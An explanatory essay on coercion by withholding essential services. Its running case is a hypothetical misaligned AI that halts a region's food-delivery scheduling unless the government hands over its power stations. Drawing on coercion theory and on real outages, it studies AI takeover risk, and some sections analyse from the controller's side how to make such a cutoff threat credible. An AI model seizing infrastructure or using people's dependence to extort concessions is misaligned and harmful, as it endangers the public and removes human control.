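# Coercion by withholding essential automated services

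## Withholding a service as an alternative to force

Coercion by withholding means getting someone to obey by threatening to stop a service they depend on, such as food deliveries, electricity, payments or transport. Landlords have done it to tenants, governments to other governments and criminal gangs to hospitals. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that ran such a service could in principle do it too, and so could a company or state that controlled the AI. No AI is known to have coerced a society this way, and the evidence on how well the method works comes from people using it on each other.

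Suppose the supermarkets, wholesalers and haulage firms in a region of two million people have all handed their scheduling to one AI system, which decides what each lorry loads and where it goes. One Monday the system tells the regional government that it will issue no schedules after Friday noon unless the government also gives it control of the region's power stations. If the government agrees, the lorries will keep running and the system will ask for nothing more.

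The AI is the controller, the party that can stop the service, and the government is the target, the party that has to answer. The demand is control of the power stations, and the threat is a halt to the schedules. If the controller carries out the halt to press its demand, that is a cutoff. The assurance is the promise that deliveries will continue and the demands will end. The AI has no soldiers and owns no food. There is food in the warehouses and the drivers are willing to work, but nobody else knows any longer which lorry should go where. If the system's developers and users never intended it to pursue such a goal, it is a misaligned AI. If a director of the scheduling company had sent the same message, the structure would be the same, but the controller would be human.

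### Coercion and brute force

The standard account of how such a threat differs from an attack comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that brute force works on an opponent's strength, while coercion works on the opponent's choices. Brute force takes, holds or destroys a place whatever the opponent would prefer, so it can also be used against things that make no choices, such as weeds or a flood. Coercion requires that the target be able to escape the harm by complying, because someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. Every coercive threat therefore needs an assurance, spoken or not, that complying will spare the target. A bargain must also be possible, which requires that the controller want what the target can do for it more than it wants the target to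 suffer, and that the target prefer complying to suffering the harm.

The term "brute force" is a little unfortunate. *Coercion Theory* (2020), a primer for practitioners, reports that military officers associate it with indiscriminate, primal violence, and that they dislike "coercion" because it suggests blackmail. Schelling's distinction depends on whether an action is meant to change the victim's behaviour, however savage it is. In his example, killing Comanches to clear them off the land was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the violence might have been similar. A cutoff can also be either. If the AI stops the lorries because it wants the fuel for itself, it is using brute force against the region, since no concession will start them again.

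Coercion can obtain things that force cannot. Schelling gave the example of "come-along" holds in unarmed combat. A blow can disable a man, but a come-along hold uses pain to make him walk to jail. An AI would need the same kind of cooperation if it wanted a parliament to pass a law or engineers to keep maintaining its data centres.

A threat can change the target's mind through punishment, which hurts the target until it yields, or through denial, which makes the target's aims unattainable so that holding out is pointless. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the book, Schelling made nearly the same distinction for defence, between resistance that blocks an attacker and resistance that only does the attacker too much harm for the attack to be worthwhile. In the food case, empty supermarket shelves would be punishment. Refusing to route fuel to the police units that the government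 might send to retake the scheduling centre would be denial, and it could work before anyone went hungry.

With punishment, the people who suffer may not be the people who decide, a problem that denial largely avoids. Schelling noted that the German bombs that fell on London in 1940 were pure violence to Londoners, but to Churchill and the government they were a cause of inefficiency, because transport failed and people came late to work or were afraid to come. If food is cut off, households will probably run out some time before the cabinet that has to answer the demand does.

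The demand can be meant to deter or to compel. Deterrence aims to stop the target from taking a step it has not yet taken, such as installing a rival scheduler. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, aims to make the target change what it is doing or give something up, such as control of the power stations. A deterrer can set up the threat and wait, perhaps indefinitely, but a compeller usually has to act first and keep going until the target responds, so it must be able to withstand the harm to itself for that long. A compeller also needs a deadline that leaves the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand.

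Compellent demands are also vaguer than deterrent ones, because "go back" does not specify how far, whereas "stay where you are" is clear. This vagueness makes it harder for the target to believe that compliance will end the demands. A government that gives up its power stations cannot easily check that it will not have to give up its water supply next. Deterrent and compellent demands become hard to tell apart when the target has already begun the unwanted act. If the rival scheduler is half installed, a demand not to install it becomes a demand to stop, which has the same problem with deadlines.

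Withholding eases some of these difficulties for the controller, and several of Schelling's examples involve it. Landlords seldom throw tenants out by hand, because it is safer to turn off the water and electricity and wait until the unflushed toilets make them leave. A blockade does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so the blockading side never has to decide at a single moment to cause a catastrophe, and the victim seems to share the blame for the damage by refusing to give in.

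President Truman used this method on an ally in June 1945. French forces had occupied the Aosta Valley, a province in northern Italy that France meant to annex, and had announced that they would treat any effort to dislodge them as hostile. Truman notified de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and the message "brought results". Schelling called this pressure "nonhostile", not quite capable of provoking an armed response. It is a clear case but a friendly one, because the demand was narrow, the French could meet it by marching home, and neither side wanted a wider quarrel. It also mixes the two routes, since an army without supplies suffers discomfort and gradually loses the ability to stay where it is.

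### A threat, or only the refusal of an offer?

Unlike an armed robber, a controller can reply that it is doing nothing to anyone and has merely declined to keep working on the old terms. Shops and employers turn people down every day, and few people call it coercion.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the usual test for such cases in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry condenses his account into six conditions, with P as the coercer and Q as the coerced: (1) P aims to keep Q from doing A; (2) P communicates a claim to Q; (3) the claim is that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it; (4) Q finds the claim credible; (5) Q does not do A; and (6) Q refrains partly to make that consequence less likely. The account also covers pushing someone into an act. Because it requires the threat to succeed,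 a defied threat counts only as attempted coercion, though some later writers disagree.

These conditions do not yet separate threats from offers, because both have the form "P will do C if and only if Q does A." A mugger or a drug company could say "your money or your life." The difference depends on a baseline, the situation the target would be in without the proposal. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the target likes less is worse than this baseline. For the region, that outcome is a week without deliveries. Deliveries arrived last week and would have arrived next week, so the AI is making a threat. A scheduling company that had never served the region and asked for the power stations in return for starting would be making an offer, though an outrageous one.

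Whether a supplier is making a threat then depends on what counts as the normal course of events. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a statistical baseline, what one would ordinarily expect to happen, from a moral baseline, what morality requires to happen. If a customer has not paid her electricity bill, disconnection is expected and the utility is entitled to do it, so warning her is ordinary commerce. If she has paid, and the utility says it will disconnect her unless she drops her objection to a new substation, it is threatening her. The two baselines lead to the same conclusion in each of these cases.

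What usually happens and what ought to happen give different baselines in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but plainly a threat compared with what ought to happen. Similarly, after a month without deliveries, an AI could propose to resume them in return for obedience and present its demand as generosity, because deliveries would be an improvement on what had become usual. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the owner's proposal is a threat.

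Nozick's other case is closer to withholding. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, a dealer threatens to stop selling drugs to a regular, addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. Nobody is owed illegal drugs, so on a moral baseline the dealer is only declining a sale. But the customer expects the supply and wants it to continue, so Nozick's rule counts the proposal as a threat. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to this rule, that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but has only made them a poorer offer.

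Whether withholding a service is coercive is least settled where the target has given up its alternatives. The region might have closed its own dispatch offices years ago because the AI was cheaper. If the contract has now expired and the controller demands control of the power stations in return for renewing it, the controller breaks no promise. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) implies that whether the demand is coercive depends on how the region lost its alternatives. In Zimmerman's example, an employer offers very low wages to a destitute person on an island. The offer is not coercive if the employer merely turned up, but it is if the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats, because the right comparison is with the life the worker could have had without that interference. By this test, the controller's demand would be coercive if it had bought up rival schedulers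 and shut them down, but not if it had simply been better than them.

Joel Feinberg thought this too lenient. According to Kiener, Feinberg held that an offer is coercive when it leaves someone no choice except to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, whoever created the predicament. On a strictly moral baseline, by contrast, a boatman who has no duty to rescue a drowning swimmer can demand a ruinous price without threatening or coercing her.

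I would not expect philosophers to settle this, and for the question of whether a population will obey, they do not have to.

A region without food is equally hungry whichever baseline is used. The region is swayed by the difference between what the controller supplies and what it could get elsewhere. The baseline matters more for blame and for how the target may respond. A government can send police against a company that breaks its contract to force it to pass a law, but it has a weaker case against a company that lets a contract lapse. A careful controller therefore has a reason to let a contract lapse rather than break it.

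### The idea in writing on AI risk

Writers on AI risk have discussed most parts of this idea for some years, but separately. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) listed mechanisms by which a misaligned AI might gain power over people. Carlsmith thought automated infrastructure, including vehicles and electrical grids, would be much easier for such a system to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. In a separate entry on human labour, Carlsmith mentioned coercion, with physical threats and blackmail as examples. In another, on destructive capacity, Carlsmith mentioned attacks on food, water and energy, and added that such threats could serve an AI's other ends. Together, the three entries come close to the food-delivery case, but Carlsmith did not connect them and offered the whole list as speculative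 illustration.

Two years later, in *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) came closer to naming the tactic. They divided the ways an AI might acquire power over people into soft power, such as persuasion, and hard power, which included violence, threats of violence and "threats of economic coercion". Their subject was deception, and they did not say what the AI would withhold or from whom.

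Neither work explains in much detail how an AI would come to control an essential service. *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as its author's own view, argues that people will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically". It gives the example of two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows the AI blindly. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and the cautious firm loses.

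Day trading is a favorable example for the essay's conclusion, because speed matters more there than in most businesses and a mistake mainly loses the firm's own money. Food and power supply are regulated, and failures there hurt the public. Carlsmith had already observed that drug companies also race to be first without any obvious collapse in safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. So the essay gives a good reason to expect the handover to AI in lightly regulated services and a weaker one elsewhere. Its scenario doesn't require threats, because the AI commandeers the systems it runs, but the same handover would also let an AI bargain by threatening to withhold the services those systems provide.

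In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control even if nobody makes demands and no AI seeks power in a coordinated way. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaces workers, wages dwindle and then spending does too, giving firms and governments less and less reason to care what people need. At the extreme, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and the economy stops maintaining supply chains people need to survive.

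The food might stop in this picture as surely as in the hypothetical region, but that would not be coercion, because no one would be making a demand or giving an assurance. A deliberate threat could still arise in two ways. First, cutting people off could become cheaper for the controller. A food company that cuts off its customers today loses its income, which limits how long it can keep up the pressure. If households came to account for only a small share of spending, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the controller would lose very little by cutting them off. Second, someone might try to reverse the drift. A government that tried to put people back in charge of food distribution would give an AI with other goals a reason to threaten a cutoff, and if the government had not yet begun, the AI would only need to deter it.

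## When a threat to stop a service gains compliance

The government in the food-delivery case has until Friday noon to decide whether to hand over its power stations. If it does, it loses control of its electricity, and the AI may stop the lorries anyway. If it refuses, the lorries will probably stop. It will comply if giving in looks like the smaller loss, which depends on whether it believes the AI's promise to keep the lorries running as well as its threat to stop them.

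### The target's calculation

Let c be the cost of complying and h the harm that a cutoff would do, measured on the same scale. Let p be the chance of a cutoff if the target defies the demand, and q the chance of a cutoff if it complies. On average, complying costs c + qh and defying costs ph. The target does better by complying when c + qh is less than ph, which rearranges to

c < (p − q) × h

This simplified model treats the government as a single person who cares only about average losses. It also holds h fixed, although the harm from a real cutoff grows with time.

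Suppose that h is 100, c is 30 and p is 0.8. If the government thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI will stop the lorries even after getting what it wants, then q is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 70. The government complies, because its expected loss is 40 if it complies and 80 if it defies. If q is 0.6 instead, the right-hand side falls to 20 and the government defies, because its expected loss from complying rises to 90. The threat is as harmful and as likely to be carried out as before, but the government no longer believes the AI's promise. With these values of h, c and p, the government stops complying once q reaches 0.5.

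The controller can sometimes make up for a weak promise by threatening greater harm. If q stays at 0.6 but h doubles to 200, the right-hand side rises to 40 and the government gives in. In *The Art of Coercion*, a book about pressure on nuclear weapons programmes, Pauly (2025) calls this a "concession gamble", in which targets accept a bigger risk of being hurt anyway to avoid something more severe. But if q equals p, the right-hand side is zero and no amount of threatened harm will produce compliance.

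The WannaCry attack of May 2017 came close to that limit. Hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them, but gave victims little reason to expect the files back. A week later only about 300 victims had paid, according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book. Some of the others presumably had backups, or nothing on the machine worth $300, so distrust can't explain every refusal.

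So far the model assumes that the AI will make no further demands. If F is the expected loss from later demands that giving in would invite, the target complies only when c + F is less than (p − q) × h. Suppose the trusting government, for which q is 0.1, thinks there is an even chance after each concession that the AI will make another demand of the same size. It should expect two demands in all, so c + F is 60, which is still less than the 70 given by (p − q) × h, and it complies. If the chance of a repeat is 60%, it should expect two and a half demands, which raises c + F to 75. It then refuses the first demand, although it would have accepted any one of them alone.

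### The controller's calculation

A controller cannot set p just by announcing it. If it stops the lorries after the government has refused, it loses income and gives the government a reason to send police or install a rival scheduler. The controller gains from the cutoff only if the government might still give in, if other targets are watching, or if the disruption is useful in itself. A rational controller will back down if it would lose more than it gains, and a target that can work this out will assume a low p.

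The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in her 2016 book *Cheap Threats* that threats are less effective when carrying them out would take little sacrifice, because even a threatener with little determination could make them. She found that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards, when the United States had reduced the sacrifice involved in using force. Reviewing the book in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Todd Sechser objected that these rates rest on 19 cases and that three of the Cold War successes are doubtful. Counting those three as failures lowers the Cold War rate to 27%.

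Sechser also asked why an adversary would doubt a state's willingness to do something that demands little of it. In Libya in 2011, Sechser argued, Muammar Qaddafi had good reason to think that the United States would not send ground troops, because President Obama had publicly ruled them out. The United States had clearly signalled that its commitment was limited. Similarly, a government threatened with a cutoff may be certain that the lorries will stop on Friday but doubt that an AI scheduler paid per delivery could afford to keep them idle for a month.

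Deadlines, partial cutoffs and automatic execution can all make a threat more credible, but each can also backfire. A deadline raises p if letting it pass without acting would embarrass the controller. But if the controller does let it pass, the next threat will be less believable. A deadline also gives the target time to fill its warehouses, which reduces h.

A partial cutoff, such as stopping deliveries every Tuesday, shows that the controller is able and willing to act. The closest military parallel is mobilising troops. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation costs money whether or not war follows and improves the odds of winning a war, but that a state that mobilises can still be bluffing. The Tuesday stoppages would likewise cost the controller income and run down the region's stocks. But they would also give the region's dispatchers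 practice in managing without the AI.

Gradual pressure can also undermine the promise that compliance will end it. In 1941 the United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, and President Roosevelt tightened sanctions on it in steps to keep Japan guessing. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* follows the scholar Dale Copeland's account, in which Japan's negotiators offered significant concessions in late August and Roosevelt responded with two more conditions. When they were again ready to comply in November, he added ten further demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo did not depend on anything they did, and chose war. The chapter accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain that decision by a fanatical and militaristic government, but each new set of demands gave Japan more reason to think that further concessions would achieve nothing.

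The AI could make execution automatic by setting the dispatch software to stop at noon on Friday unless the government hands over control of the power stations first. The AI would then have no later chance to back down, so p is close to 1, provided the government knows about the arrangement and believes it. But the government also has to believe that complying will prevent the stoppage. Pauly argues that coercers often fail to convince their targets of this, because in making a threat more credible they lose control over whether it happens. If the software might not recognise the transfer, or if nobody can cancel the stoppage, q rises along with p. The AI would need a cancellation mechanism as reliable as the cutoff.

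### Military threats from 1918 to 2001

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state threatened another, to measure how often targets give in. Each case had to include an explicit demand for a material change in the status quo and a threat of military force if the target refused. The dataset excludes threats between states already at war, threats against rebels or terrorist groups, and demands that a target merely accept something the challenger had already seized. Threats did not need a deadline to be included, and few had one. Sechser kept probable bluffs and pretexts for war because targets could not always recognise them at the time.

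A threat counted as a success only if the target voluntarily met the main substance of the demand. The 1991 threat against Iraq over Kuwait counted as a failure because Iraq withdrew only after a war. By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats succeeded, or 41.4%. Sechser notes that two studies of deterrent threats found higher success rates, about 59% and 50%. This fits the common belief that compellence is harder than deterrence, but the studies covered different kinds of crisis. Success rates from research on economic sanctions are not directly comparable either, because that research defines success differently.

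| Type of threat | Cases | Full compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger outspent the target militarily | 163 | 59 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spent less than the target | 47 | 28 | 59.6% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 162 | 81 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 48 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Challenger alone had nuclear weapons | 33 | 6 | 18.2% |
| All other cases | 177 | 81 | 45.8% |

These figures are bivariate comparisons, which set one characteristic against the outcome without holding anything else constant, and Sechser offers them only as a first test. The main difficulty is selection, since states choose whom to threaten, when and over what, and the cases in the dataset are therefore not a random sample of disputes. This makes the figures an unreliable basis for concluding that a state should mobilise its army but keep it small.

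Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes with its neighbours. In 50 of them, the neighbour gives way before the strong state makes a threat. The strong state makes threats in the other 50, where the neighbours are more stubborn, and wins 18. A weak state also has 100 disputes, but it makes threats only in the ten where it is most confident, and wins six. A dataset of threats would show a success rate of 36% for the strong state and 60% for the weak one, even though the strong state got its way 68 times and the weak one six times. These numbers are invented, but they show how the pattern in the real data could arise even if military power helps. Strong states may also succeed less often because they demand more.

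The show-of-force figures have a similar problem. A state that cares a great deal about a dispute is more likely to mobilise, and the target may be yielding to that determination, which it could have detected in other ways. Even if shows of force do cause compliance, scholars disagree about why. According to Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, some theories hold that visible military action makes backing down politically damaging, and others that it shifts the balance of power. In a cutoff, a public ultimatum might work as well as a partial stoppage if the political damage is what counts, but if the shift in power counts, the controller would have to actually weaken the target, for example by running down its stocks.

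### Why strength can work against a controller

Theory nevertheless gives good reason to think that strength can lead to more refusals. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* starts from the assumption that a controller does not know how much its target will concede. Suppose that a weak target would give up as much as 30 to avoid a conflict and a tough one only 10, and that the controller has no chance of taking anything by force. It can ask for 10 and always succeed, or ask for 30 and succeed only against weak targets. If the controller would lose 20 in a conflict, asking for 30 brings a larger expected gain when the chance of facing a tough target is below 40%. If it would lose only 10, the limit rises to 50%. A controller that loses less by carrying out its threat therefore makes riskier demands and meets more refusals, but its gains are also larger on average.

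The possibility of a second demand makes weak targets harder to coerce. If a weak target gives in, the controller learns that it is weak and demands 30 next time. If it refuses, it loses 30 in the resulting conflict, but the controller takes it for a tough target and demands only 10 next time. Suppose the target counts a future loss at half its size because the loss is distant and may never happen. Its total loss is then 35 if it refuses (30 plus half of 10), and the present demand plus 15 if it gives in. It will therefore accept a demand of up to 20, whereas it would have accepted up to 30 if it had expected no second demand.

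Sechser illustrated the argument with Finland's refusal of Soviet demands in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, several islands and a change to the border near Leningrad. Finland refused and fought for more than three months. Perhaps 127,000 Soviets died, but Finland eventually ceded more territory than Stalin had first demanded. A challenger could avoid such refusals by asking for less or by offering something in return. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that strong challengers tend to do too little of this because they underestimate what giving in would do to the target's reputation. An analysis of more than 200 threats in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) provides some statistical support, finding that targets were more willing to give in when they did not expect future challenges.

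Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, offer a simpler explanation. A target may refuse because it expects a powerful challenger to keep making demands even if it complies, so it would gain nothing by giving up what it has. For a population facing an AI, resisting to build a reputation makes sense only if the AI will learn from the resistance and demand less. If more demands will come regardless, the population can sensibly refuse even an AI that learns nothing.

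Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. What a coercer does to make its threat believable tends to make its promise not to punish a compliant target less believable. Some coercers mean to attack anyway, but Pauly also gives reasons a sincere one might punish a target that has complied. It may have tied several demands to one punishment. South Africa's leaders, for example, refused to give way on nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. A coercer may also have allies who want more than it does and can act on their own. And a concession may reveal something that makes the coercer angrier or greedier.

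The corresponding remedies are to attach a separate punishment to each demand, control potential spoilers, and show the target how much the coercer already knows. In 2003 Britain and the United States shared with Libya their intelligence on its secret nuclear programme, and Qaddafi gave the programme up. Eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow him. A promise gains compliance only if the target believes it, whether or not the coercer later keeps it.

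Pauly counted concessions in 15 of 21 attempts to coerce states over their nuclear programmes, so the dilemma is often manageable. This 71% rate is not comparable with Sechser's 41.4%, because Pauly counted partial and temporary concessions as successes.

Cebul and colleagues tested how power affects both the threat and the promise in a survey experiment. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and threatened to put pressure on American forces in the region if it refused. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that either China or the United States had military superiority there. They also read that China had either kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam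 or pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to act if the United States refused and if it complied. Giving China military superiority made its threat more credible by 0.40 points and its promise less credible by 0.18. A record of keeping its deal with Vietnam made China's promise more credible by 0.34 points and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, but had no detectable effect on the threat's credibility.

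Superiority reduced resistance too, by 0.18 points on a four-point scale, so in this experiment strength helped China overall. In terms of the inequality, it raised p more than q. Cebul and colleagues note that the typical respondent thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so p had plenty of room to rise. They suggest that when a threat is already close to certain, extra power might mostly weaken the promise, but the experiment did not test this. The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

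### Making an AI's promise believable

An AI that runs a region's deliveries is close to the case that Cebul and colleagues left untested. The government has little doubt that the AI can stop the lorries, and the AI can repeat its demand at any time, because the region will depend on it just as much after the government complies. F is therefore likely to be large.

If the AI demands the power stations and gets them, it can threaten to cut off food and electricity together, and its next demand will be harder to refuse. Pauly compares this to Hawaii, whose sugar industry came to depend on American buyers after Hawaii signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876. When the agreement came up for renewal, the United States used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

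A record of restraint would help, since a single kept agreement changed opinions in the survey experiment. But an AI's record may belong to an earlier version of the system, or to a period when its operators could still correct it. Concern for its reputation also restrains a controller only while that reputation is useful to it. If the AI needed just two concessions to get everything it wanted, it would have no reason to protect its reputation after the second.

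An AI's promise not to cut people off once they comply would be more believable if it still needed the region's engineers to maintain its data centres, or its customers' money to pay for them, because it would then lose something by breaking the promise. This protection would weaken as machines took over the maintenance and households became less important as customers.

The AI could also give up some of its power to repeat the threat. The government might transfer the power stations one at a time, and after each transfer the AI would hand back part of the delivery network and the software to run it. Neither side would have to trust the other with more than one step, and the harm from a future cutoff would shrink with each step. An AI that wanted lasting control over the region would not agree to this, so a refusal would be evidence of that aim.

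An outside guarantor could also help, if the controller cannot put pressure on it. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil money in return for five detainees, with Qatar overseeing the funds. Iran released the detainees. Before Iran had used any of the money, Hamas, which it supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again. A guarantor of the food deliveries would be open to similar pressure if it relied on the same AI for its own payments or power.

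Unlike a government, an AI could offer to let the target inspect its code. This might work well for a short program that cancels the Friday stoppage when the transfer arrives, because engineers could read and test it. Inspecting a large neural network would be much less reassuring, because its goals are not written down in the code. The inspected copy also might not be the one that keeps running the lorries, and inspection would not reveal what the company that owns the AI might later retrain it to do.

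The controller's simplest option is to demand something that gives it no new leverage over the target, as Truman did when he told the French to leave the Aosta Valley. The regional government would have less reason to fear a second demand if the AI asked for a single payment rather than the power stations.

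## How fast harm sets in when power, payments, food or transport stop

The harm from a cutoff grows with time, faster for some services than for others. If the AI stops the lorries at noon on Friday, people will still eat that evening because there is food in their kitchens and in the shops. If it ran the power stations and shut them down, the lights would go out at once.

How much leverage a controller gets depends partly on how badly people need the service. A region could lose its streaming services for a month without any government considering handing over a power station to get them back. Leverage also depends on whether people have a substitute, such as cash for cards, and whether another provider could take over. Having several providers helps only if the others have spare capacity and do not all rely on the same supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike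 crashed computers at airlines and hospitals around the world on the same day. Passengers had many airlines to choose from, but several of them ran the same security software.

### Reserve time and replacement time

Leverage also depends on timing. Reserve time is how long the target can manage on stocks and backups after the service stops. Replacement time is how long it needs to restore the service without the controller. Subtracting one from the other gives a simple measure of exposure:

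unprotected days = replacement time − reserve time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region's shops and homes hold six days of food and its hauliers need 14 days to rebuild their own dispatch offices. The region then faces eight unprotected days. If the hauliers needed only five days, the food would outlast the rebuilding by one day. The cutoff would still cost the region money and cause disruption, but nobody would need to go hungry.

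The government can change both numbers. The AI made its demand on Monday, four days before the deadline. If the hauliers start rebuilding that day, they will finish ten days after the cutoff instead of 14, leaving four unprotected days. If the government also puts everyone on two-thirds rations, six days of food will last nine, leaving one unprotected day. Nine days of short rations and one day without food would be miserable, but the demand would be much easier to defy than if people faced eight days without food.

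The six days are an average, though. A household with one day of food and no money to buy more would face nine unprotected days even with the early start, so the government would come under pressure well before the regional stock ran out. The formula also doesn't measure how bad each day is. Most healthy adults can get through a day without food, but a day without power can kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home.

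Accidental failures are the best available measurements of how fast harm sets in, but they differ from a deliberate cutoff. After an accident, everyone who runs the service wants it back, whereas a controller withholding it could refuse to help or obstruct repairs, so replacing the service would take longer. However, four days' notice of a cutoff would give people time to prepare, which they seldom have before an accident.

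### Electricity

Payments, food and transport all need electricity. A grid stores very little of it, so generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. When generation falls too far below consumption, automatic equipment disconnects generators to protect them, which can make the shortage worse.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. It was the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the official investigation from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, puts the number of people affected at 60 million. The trade publication Digital Substation, drawing on the investigators' final report, says the collapse took about 90 seconds and restoration took 12 hours in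 Portugal and 16 in Spain.

Backups then began to run down. Mobile phone masts in Portugal have batteries that last two to eight hours, and operators support the most critical masts with diesel generators, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. The share of Portuguese mobile users without service is normally below 0.1%. *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, a study by the network-testing company Ookla based on crowdsourced data, found that it passed 10% within two hours and rose to more than a third that evening. In the worst-hit areas it exceeded 60%. People had great difficulty reaching the 112 emergency number from fixed lines, but could still get through where at least one mobile network worked, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025).

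Engineers restarted the Iberian grid with help from hydropower and connections to France and Morocco, according to the German university FAU (2025). Replacement time was short partly because the neighbours still had power and partly because the blackout destroyed little equipment. When Storm Kristin wrecked communications infrastructure in Portugal in 2026, the regulator expected repairs to take longer than after the blackout, according to ECO's *Restoration of communications 'remains complex'*. A controller that only switches a service off leaves the equipment intact, so replacement time would depend on whether the target's own engineers could run the service without the controller's software.

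*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* compares deaths with the number expected for that week, given temperature, holidays and earlier trends. On 28 April, the day of the blackout, there were eight reported deaths and little excess. Over the next two days, Spain had about 167 more deaths than expected, especially among women aged 85 and over. The analysis found no clear excess in Portugal. The estimate for Spain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 28 to 300, but if it is roughly right, most of the deaths came after the power had returned.

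The Texas grid failure of February 2021 affected fewer people than the Iberian outage but was much deadlier. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and temperatures stayed below freezing for over six days. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the US energy regulator and the body that sets grid reliability standards. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. A grandmother and three children died in a house fire while using a fireplace to keep warm. The Iberian outage lasted less than a day in mild spring weather, which suggests that the season a controller chooses could matter as much as the number of people it cuts off.

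In Texas, the gas and electricity failures made each other worse. Freezing weather and power cuts stopped gas wells, and power stations that burned the gas then ran short of fuel. Grid operators cut off some customers to prevent a total collapse, but these included gas facilities that supplied the power stations. At one point the operators had nine minutes to prevent a further loss of about 17,000 megawatts of generation, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid.

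Burst pipes and power cuts also lowered water pressure, and authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water before drinking or cooking with it. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

Other providers could do little for Texas because its grid can import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts. One neighbouring grid operator imported nearly 13,000 megawatts at the peak. At their worst points, the two neighbouring operators together cut off 3,418 megawatts of demand, while Texas cut off 20,000. Imports explain only part of this difference, because the neighbours had also lost fewer generators.

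### Payments

Electronic payments can stop almost as soon as power or the connection fails, because each one needs both. Card transactions in Spain fell by nearly 55% on the day of the blackout, according to The Local's *How much money Spain recommends you keep at home for emergencies* (2026). That figure includes a normal morning, so the fall during the blackout itself was probably steeper. Some people could not pay for a ticket home or for food that the shops had in stock.

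Cash is the obvious substitute when electronic payments stop. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025) examined the use of cash in four crises and argued that it gives the whole payment system a fallback because it works offline. The paper was written for the European Central Bank, which issues euro banknotes and has an interest in people using them, but its argument is hard to dispute for a blackout lasting an afternoon. However, cash machines also failed that day (Carbon Brief, *What we do*, 2025), so many people had only the cash already in their wallets. A longer stoppage would also disrupt wages, pensions and payments between firms, for which banknotes are a poor substitute.

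Payments can fail without a power cut. On 8 July 2022 a configuration error brought down the network of Rogers, a large Canadian telecoms company, for about 26 hours. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review. These customers included institutions that provide electronic payments, including the money-transfer service Interac e-Transfer, so even a Canadian who used a different phone company could have trouble paying. Global News reported that the outage also affected health care and law enforcement.

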